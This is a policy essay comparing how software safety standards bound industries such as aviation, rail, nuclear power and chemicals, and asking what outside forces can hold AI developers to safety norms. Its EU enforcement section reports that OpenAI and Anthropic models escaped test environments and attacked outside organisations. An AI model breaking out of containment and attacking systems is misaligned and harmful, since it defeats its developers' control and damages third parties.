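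The system had gone through the railway's formal approval process and had been in use on the line since 2011. Investigators found that its safety justification drew on documents from another project, which was still unfinished when the Cambrian system entered service. Neither the railway nor the independent assessor had noticed that one software failure could both remove the limits and hide that they were missing. As with the MAX, the designers relied on a person to catch a software error without establishing that the person could do it.

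### Who decides how dangerous a failure is?

Most software safety standards base the amount of work required on someone's judgement of how bad a failure would be. If that judgement is too low, developers may follow the standard carefully and still do too little. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer a low rating. A higher rating for MCAS could have meant the expense of a second sensor, more analysis and perhaps simulator training, so Boeing had a reason to prefer a lower one. Making a standard's top level stricter strengthens this incentive, because a company then saves more by keeping a system below that level.

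Only the MAX is good evidence of commercial pressure on the rating itself. Complacency seems to explain more of what happened with the Nimrod, and the Cambrian designers may simply have missed a possibility. All three cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often engineers classify hazards correctly. Even so, somebody has to check how a company chose its level as well as whether it did the work for that level.

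More detailed rules would help only up to a point. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand extra care for safety-critical parts, but which parts are critical "would always be a matter of interpretation". Deciding when a new model is only a light modification of an old one also takes interpretation. The 737 MAX was the twelfth model derived from an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and parts of it still had to meet only the rules of that time.

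The international reviewers wanted the FAA to judge changes by their effect on the whole aircraft and to make manufacturers justify the response times they assume for pilots. They also recommended that each manufacturer have a safety group independent of its designers, with enough authority to influence the design. Rushby had earlier suggested a technical safeguard, in which a simple, separate program checks whether a system is obeying the aircraft's basic safety requirements. If the system violates them, other systems ignore its output. The checking program could catch a mistake in the detailed requirements, provided engineers had got the basic ones right.

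Congress addressed some of these problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check assumptions about how people will respond. It must also individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids manufacturers to interfere with their work.

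Congress soon relaxed one part of the law. The Act had barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Congress exempted them just as it arrived, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

Other changes have taken years. In 2019 the reviewers complained that slow rulemaking let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance" when assessing the safety of their systems, but the FAA did not update the underlying rule until August 2024. Earlier that year it required large manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, which are meant to make them look for hazards continually and act on what they find. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply, more than eight years after the Lion Air crash.

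## What separates the standards that bound from those that were bypassed?

Developers have mostly followed software safety standards when they could not sell or use a product until someone else accepted it, and when whoever accepted it could tell good work from bad. Neither an order to follow a standard nor a fatal accident has been enough by itself.

The table compares the main cases. The "adopting side" is whoever chose the standard and had to judge whether developers met it. Some entries, especially those on expertise and pace of change, are rough judgements.

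| Case | Gate | Who bears the loss | Buyer's share of the market | Expertise on the adopting side | Tools and trained people | Pace of design change | Triggering accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178, airliners | Yes | Makers, airlines and passengers | Many buyers | High, but mostly makers' staff | Scarce in 1985, later plentiful | Slow | None | Bound |
| Def Stan 00-55, British defence | Only through contracts | The ministry and its crews | Large in defence, small in software | Good in research, thin on projects | Scarce | Slow | None | Bound on few projects, then dropped |
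| Software checks at Sizewell B | Yes | The operator and the public | One project | High | Scarce, then over 80 people | Slow | None | Bound |
| Ada, US defence | None that worked | Whoever maintained the software | Dominant in the 1970s, not by the 1990s | Low among managers | Poor compilers, few programmers | Slow in weapons, fast elsewhere | None | Mostly ignored, then dropped |
| Proof, Paris metro | RATP's acceptance, later state approval too | RATP and passengers | Large customer of a few suppliers | High | RATP paid for tools | Slow | None, but tests found unsafe behaviour | Bound |
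| Automatic braking, US railways | A deadline for lines already running | Railways and passengers | Railways bought it themselves | Mixed | Not ready in 2008 | Slow | Chatsworth, 2008 | Bound, five years late |
| ISO 26262, cars | None in the US | Carmakers and road users | Carmakers are suppliers' main customers | High | Mostly in place | Moderate | None | Widely adopted, depth unclear |
| UL 4600, self-driving cars in the US | Some state permits, none federal | Developers and road users | Robotaxi firms run their own cars | High in companies, lower among regulators | Still developing | Fast | Tempe, 2018 | Followed selectively |

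### Two orders from Congress

Congress required both Ada and automatic braking by law. In each case the people who had to comply objected to the cost, and the technology was not ready when the rule came in. Ada, by the available counts, never made up much more than a third of the Pentagon's weapons code while the rule lasted, but the railways eventually had automatic braking working on every line the law covered.

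The Pentagon had to enforce the use of Ada on its own programme managers, and it never really tried. The railways answered to a separate agency, which did not have to pay for the equipment. It was also easy to see which railways had complied, because a line either has working train control or it doesn't. Hardly anyone outside a weapons project knows which language its programmers are using.

Poor compilers and a shortage of programmers made Ada harder to adopt, but they cannot fully explain its failure. Many avionics companies were just as unprepared for DO-178A in 1985, but they had to learn it. A Pentagon manager who could not find Ada programmers could hire C programmers instead.

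### The same mathematics in Britain and Paris

Formal proof lasted in Paris but not in British defence, although it worked on both line 14 and the Royal Navy's helicopter-landing system. Technical merit therefore does not explain the difference. Neither does who bore the loss, because both RATP and the ministry expected to keep their equipment for decades and to pay for its faults.

The clearest difference is that RATP could check its suppliers' work, while the ministry inspected none of the proofs for the helicopter-landing system. RATP's suppliers could also apply what they learned to other metros.

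Sizewell B is a useful comparison because it was also in Britain and faced the same shortage of mathematicians. Its analysts used a tool that came out of the ministry's research. They finished the work because a separate regulator could keep the reactor from running. This suggests that money could overcome Britain's shortage of trained people, at least on one very expensive project.

### Accidents with a known remedy

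Toyota's unintended acceleration and the Chatsworth train collision both caused a national outcry, but only the collision led to a law requiring new safety technology.

The Chatsworth collision killed more people than any single Toyota crash, but it probably mattered more that nobody seriously disputed its cause. Investigators also had a remedy ready. In Toyota's case, NASA and the plaintiffs' experts disagreed about whether the software had caused any crash, so it was much less clear what a new rule should require.

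Knowing the cause of an accident and having a remedy ready may not be enough to get the remedy adopted. Earlier collisions, for example, had not persuaded most railways to install automatic braking. Reformers seem to have only a short time after an accident to get a rule passed, and they may miss several such chances before they succeed.

### When a customer takes the place of the law

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 are both voluntary in the United States, but ISO 26262 spread much further. Carmakers could demand it from their suppliers, whereas a robotaxi company usually writes its own driving software and runs its own cars, so no customer can demand UL 4600 from it.

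Other industries use contracts in the same way. Clark and Hadfield (2020) note in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that Nike, Apple and Walmart write rules on workplace safety and child labour into their contracts with suppliers. After the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, European retailers went further and signed an agreement that let outside arbitrators enforce its safety commitments and gave trade unions seats on its governing board.

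Lawsuits gave carmakers another reason to adopt ISO 26262, but liability works better in some industries than in others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that market forces add to the pressure from lawsuits when a product injures its buyers. Drivers who hear that a car is dangerous can choose another make, but the market does less to protect people living near a chemical plant, who have no such choice. Liability also weakens when a company cannot pay. A firm worth $1 billion loses no more by causing $10 billion of damage than by causing $1 billion. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the case for insurance, but these points are standard economics.

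### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

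King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each line of business in each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, and compared each facility with that figure:

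relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

This does not prove joining made companies worse. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, and members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not measurably speed up its members' progress on pollution. Its effect on accidents is less clear, and some later estimates suggest members had fewer.

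King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more effective programmes have an outside threat behind them and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that a company without a certificate could still sell chemicals. An independent assessor of railway signalling has more influence, because the authorities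 will not let the equipment into service without the assessment.

The nuclear industry's scheme had more success. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They feared that a second accident anywhere would close all their plants. One chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", a remark that gave Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, its title.

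Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, draw on this history to explain how INPO put pressure on its members. Once a year, in what one executive called "management by embarrassment", it gathered the chief executives and showed them every company's grade, from one to five. The best received praise and a plaque, and the worst had to discuss their problems in front of their peers.

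INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but its inspectors softened their criticism because executives worried about who might read it. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, which made the reports franker but kept them from the public.

Embarrassment did not always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors repeatedly found that managers were not enforcing standards. INPO's president wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, with little effect. INPO then set up a panel of industry executives, whose criticism was so harsh that the company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also acted, ordering Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

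INPO had no legal authority of its own, and the commission did not routinely use its reports in place of government inspections, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). But a bad grade could affect a plant's insurance premiums and coverage, according to presentation slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

American reactors improved. In the early 1970s they produced less than half of the electricity they could have produced running constantly at full power, and by 2010 they produced about 91%. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but also point to mergers, which put more plants under experienced operators, and to pricing rules that rewarded reliable plants.

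Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, was less impressed with INPO. Its standards were stricter than the government's, so a plant in decline would fail them first. If INPO could enforce its standards, he argued, no plant should ever have declined far enough to break the government's rules. He named eight plants with serious problems, seven of which had closed for more than a year. These cases are good evidence that INPO sometimes failed, but they do not show how many other plants it corrected in time.

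INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster that had damaged a whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox suggest several reasons INPO did better. It had fewer members, price regulation limited competition among them, and it had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The chemical companies were mainly protecting their public image, which a trade association can improve through publicity without reducing pollution.

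### Penalties that a regulator can afford to use

Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* offers a general explanation of why a regulator in the background matters. He argues that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", provided they also have a range of milder penalties. He later developed this idea into a pyramid of penalties with the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres. An inspector starts at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of a licence.

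*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes how inspectors are meant to use the pyramid. They begin at the bottom, move up if a company resists, and move back down once it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that companies out for profit would exploit a regulator that only persuaded, but that a regulator that mostly punished would spend its time in court and lose the goodwill of companies that wanted to comply.

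Aviation authorities can question a plan or ask for more tests at each review, long before they have to refuse a certificate. On the American railways, by contrast, strict enforcement of the 2015 deadline could have stopped so many trains that Congress extended it. Companies may reasonably doubt that anyone will impose a penalty that is so hard to use.

The pyramid also depends on the regulator knowing who is cooperating, as Cruise appeared to be until California learned about the dragging.

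### How cost pressure wears down a standard

A company that complies with a standard at first may later stop. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three limits: the point where the organisation loses too much money, the point where its staff have more work than they can manage, and the point where an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the third limit.

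People notice the limits on money and workload every day, but the limit of safe operation is much harder to see. A small shortcut usually does no harm, partly because backup systems catch the resulting errors, so it becomes normal. Eventually an ordinary mistake causes a disaster, and investigators find that many people had been taking reasonable-looking shortcuts for years.

Uber's decision to put one person in each test car instead of two fits Rasmussen's model. So does Boeing's extension of MCAS, which gave the software more control over the aircraft without a full review of the dangers. But almost any disaster can be made to fit the model afterwards, so it is more useful for predicting where the pressure will grow.

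Taylor and Wolak make such a prediction about nuclear plants that sell electricity at market prices. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices averaged $50 to $60 when they wrote, but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. For a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts, the margin over running costs in one hour would be:

normal price: ($55 − $15) × 1,000 = $40,000

peak price: ($3,000 − $15) × 1,000 ≈ $3 million

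An operator who notices a possible fault during a heatwave would therefore lose about 75 times as much by shutting down for an hour. Under the older system, regulators let owners recover their reasonable costs and little more, so owners had no such reward for running a reactor that might be faulty.

Cost pressure can affect the regulator too. In 2001 government inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it down. Senior officials held back, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers inspecting the reactor found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into its steel vessel.

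### Where the experts work

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how "epistemic communities" influence governments. These are networks of specialists who share an understanding of a problem, agree on what counts as evidence and want similar policies. Officials are most likely to turn to them when a problem is unfamiliar and the consequences of a decision are uncertain. Their influence lasts longer if members take jobs in the bodies that make the decisions.

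Aviation fits this account well because experts wrote DO-178 and help decide whether software meets it. RATP's permanent laboratory fits too, as does the decline of formal methods at IBM after some of their supporters moved to other jobs.

British defence had able specialists too, and they got Def Stan 00-55 published. But engineers in industry disputed that suppliers could meet it, so officials got conflicting expert advice. Even when experts agree, their advice may not bind. The committee that studied Ada agreed on keeping it for weapons but could only advise the Pentagon, whereas RATP's specialists help decide whether software goes into service.

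### What eight cases cannot settle

The table has eight cases and seven possible explanations. Even if each explanation could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations, most of which never occurred. The explanations also tend to occur together. Airliners, reactors and the Paris metro all combine a demanding gate, strong expertise and slow-changing designs, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters most. The paired comparisons help a little, but every pair differs in more than one respect.

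These cases are also ones that somebody wrote about, often because an accident led to an inquiry or an advocate wanted to publicise a success. A standard that a company quietly followed for 20 years, or ignored without harm, would probably not appear among them.

Knowing the outcome can also distort the entries in the table. The sociologist Charles Perrow rated industries by how complex and tightly connected their systems were, to explain why some had more accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, quotes his admission that he might have inferred some of the ratings from the accidents. Rating RATP's expertise as high because its software worked would be the same mistake. Leveson and colleagues also object to giving a whole industry one rating, because designs within it differ. That objection applies to this table too,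 because the FAA's system rejected a very bad program for the C-130J and later approved MCAS.

A sceptic could draw a simpler conclusion from the table, that safety engineers keep their influence only where technology already changes slowly. In the clearest successes, designs last for decades, which gives committees time to write rules and engineers time to learn them. Self-driving cars, the fastest-moving case, have the weakest compliance of the cases still in progress.

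Slow technological change is not enough to make a standard bind, because British military equipment changed slowly and Def Stan 00-55 still failed. It is harder to say whether slow change is necessary. California's permits changed what Cruise did within weeks, even though the company's technology was developing fast. But that was a single decision about honesty and road safety, and no detailed software standard has yet bound a fast-moving industry for decades.

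Strict approval may also be part of why some technologies change slowly. Boeing kept deriving new models from the 737 partly because a new design would have needed far more certification and pilot training. Aviation authorities are now keeping neural networks out of flight controls until someone can show they are safe. If airliners had never needed certificates, their software might have changed as quickly as phone software.

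## What outside forces can hold AI developers to a safety norm?

The strongest outside force in late 2026 is the European Commission, which can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model (the kind behind chatbots and AI agents) or order the model off the market after release. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires approval before release. California can fine large developers for breaking their own published safety rules, and New York will soon be able to. Lawsuits, insurers and customers add some pressure, but one customer, the US defence department, used its buying power in 2026 to demand fewer limits on AI.

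### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them for "systemic risks", reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control as examples of these risks.

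The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains how a powerful system could stay below that threshold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the threshold, if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify them first.

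Most leading developers plan to comply through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks them to write a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, although signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

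Like DO-178, the code is optional, and a company that rejects it must show that it meets the law in some other way. But its legal effect is limited. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

### The Commission's first case

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, and it can evaluate one before release, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But developers can release a model without waiting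 for an evaluation.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have their documents ready. His firm represents developers in dealings with the office.

The office already had a difficult case. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

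The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, but the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the decision could slip to January. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. The Commission has been much slower, even allowing for the first few weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when it had no enforcement powers.

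It may also lack the legal authority to punish either company. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but legal experts doubted it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question in October. Even strict checks at release would have come too late to prevent these incidents. California avoided this problem with self-driving cars by requiring a permit to test them on public roads.

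The AI Office has few people to judge what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the office's powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. By comparison, RATP's laboratory had 30 staff to check the software for RATP's Paris lines alone.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. In November three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check this evidence, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in tests. They also wanted the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary, much as Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties suggests.

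Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, also criticise the Act's reliance on self-regulation. Their criticism is not entirely independent of the letter, because two of them work for The Future Society, one of the groups behind it. They add that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent can choose new actions and use new tools, so its risks may change without any change to the model.

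### Waiting for European standards

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in lifts. Their makers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the system. These duties are broad, so the EU relies on harmonised standards for the detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker that follows it is legally presumed to comply, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

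CENELEC, which wrote the railway standard EN 50128, is developing the standards with its sister organisation CEN through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission reviews the content of each standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

The committee originally had only nine months to work from the final text of the Act. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, 14 months before that text appeared, and wanted them by April 2025. By comparison, the DO-178C committee took more than six years to revise a standard its members already knew well. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to begin.

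In October 2025 the two organisations tried to speed up the development of standards by letting drafts skip the final vote if they passed public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Comments made during the consultation would not be addressed until the next edition, so standards could be published with mistakes that experts had already pointed out.

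One standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. It was ready in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

Governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be its main contact for enforcement.

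The EU responded by postponing the duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law known as the digital omnibus, which would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&amp;O Shearman (2026):

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
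|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Built into products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

A fixed start date for the law is probably better for safety, because if the law could not start until the standards were ready, companies with engineers on the committee would gain by working slowly. But a fixed date holds only until lawmakers change it, as happened when American railways missed the deadline for automatic braking.

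The final law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, and whether a system counts now depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A company may so be tempted to describe a system as a convenience, just as Boeing had reason to prefer a lower hazard rating for MCAS. A maker that sells even one unit before the new rules start can also keep selling the same design without meeting them until it significantly changes that design.

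Products covered by Europe's machinery rules are no longer in the main system at all. Instead, the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU press release on the law.

High-risk systems must be checked before sale, but usually the maker does the check. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The Commission itself will assess systems that fall under the AI Office and require an outside check. These systems would have to pass before sale, but the requirement covers only a narrow range of systems and excludes the general-purpose models themselves.

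### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

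The law makes a company's voluntary promises binding, but each company decides what to promise and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year.

Whether a developer has broken a safety commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. They disagreed about an ambiguous sentence OpenAI had written in the framework, which could be read as requiring the safeguards for every model with strong hacking abilities, or only for those that could also work independently for long periods.

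New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators amended it. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

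### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article from the news site Transformer, compares three federal proposals that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator intervene but would not set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

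| Rule | Who could stop a release? | On what evidence? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission | Company documents and its own evaluations | Usually after release, with no fixed deadline |
| EU, high-risk systems | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside assessor | Technical records and tests | Before sale, from December 2027 |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Nobody directly, though states can seek fines | False statements or a broken framework | After the violation |
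| FRONTIER and SAFE AI (proposed) | A federal regulator | Evaluations | When it finds a danger |
| MONITOR (proposed) | A federal regulator | Evaluations | Before release |

Without a gate, a regulator that can block a model still has to find the danger in time.

### Voluntary standards

Companies can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. Accredited bodies have certified companies that comply, including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. But the standard sets no limit on what a model may do, and each company chooses which of the listed controls apply to it and explains any it leaves out. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but it is little evidence that a particular model is safe.

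The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework but does not certify companies that follow it. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it assigns responsibility, works out where a system could do harm, tests for that harm and decides what to do about it.

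The framework has gained some legal weight in Texas. Under a state AI law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation in an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance or a similar framework. German courts can use ISO 26262 in a similar way. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, but it can also reward paperwork.

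### Lawsuits and insurers

Lawsuits have already changed some products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, which faced similar suits, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. No court had ordered either change, and bad publicity probably mattered too.

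A new European product liability directive will make such claims easier. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A company that ignores the AI Act could therefore face damages as well as a fine. As in the Toyota case, though, this pressure comes only after somebody gets hurt.

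Insurers can act earlier, because they can inspect a company's work before they agree to cover it. But insurance can make a company less careful, since somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. Some insurers have paid for safety research or enforced their own safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to attract business, or encouraged customers to treat safety checks as a formality and hide information.

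Some insurers are avoiding AI risks instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes a risk has no financial reason to inspect for it.

Trout does not expect this to correct itself, and suggests that governments require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, much as nuclear utilities feared the next accident at one another's plants. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because that insurer would have little independence. He thinks a broad requirement to insure against everyday harms would do less good, partly because customers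 and ordinary lawsuits already discourage many of them.

The hardest part of insuring AI developers would be setting the premium. Insurers have long records of car crashes and house fires but none of AI catastrophes, so their early premiums would depend heavily on expert judgement. If they guessed too low, a developer could treat the premium as a small business expense. Insurers also could not stop a release by refusing cover unless the law barred uninsured companies from releasing models.

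### Customers who want fewer limits

Some large customers ask for evidence of safety. Microsoft, for example, requires certain suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Carmakers spread ISO 26262 in a similar way. But a business that buys access to a leading model has much less influence over the model's developer than a carmaker has over a brake supplier, because the business is one of many customers and has only a few developers to choose from.

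The US defence department has more influence. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to add wording to AI contracts permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons.

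On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. That threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as its contract with the department. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the deal ruled out the same two uses, but critics thought the deal's references to lawful purposes left the department more freedom.

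Officials argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a product. That is a reasonable position on who should control military policy, but these restrictions were also safety limits, since Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon, which had let its managers ignore its own Ada rule without penalty in the 1990s, tried in 2026 to punish Anthropic for keeping a limit it did not want.

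Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law. A developer with other customers and enough money for lawyers could afford to fight the government in court, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have had to give in.

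## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments when it was costly?

AI companies have kept some costly safety commitments and weakened or dropped others. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic risked its federal business by refusing to drop two limits on military use, and also withdrew a promise to stop training models if it could not make them safe. Since August 2026, the leading companies have also paused training or held back finished models without being ordered to by a regulator, and each company decides for itself when to resume.

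### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to publish what the models could and could not do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included no measurable limits on what a model could do and no penalties for companies that broke their promises.

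Later that year the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a stricter approach. A company would decide in advance how much risk was too much, commit to particular safeguards at each level of risk, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

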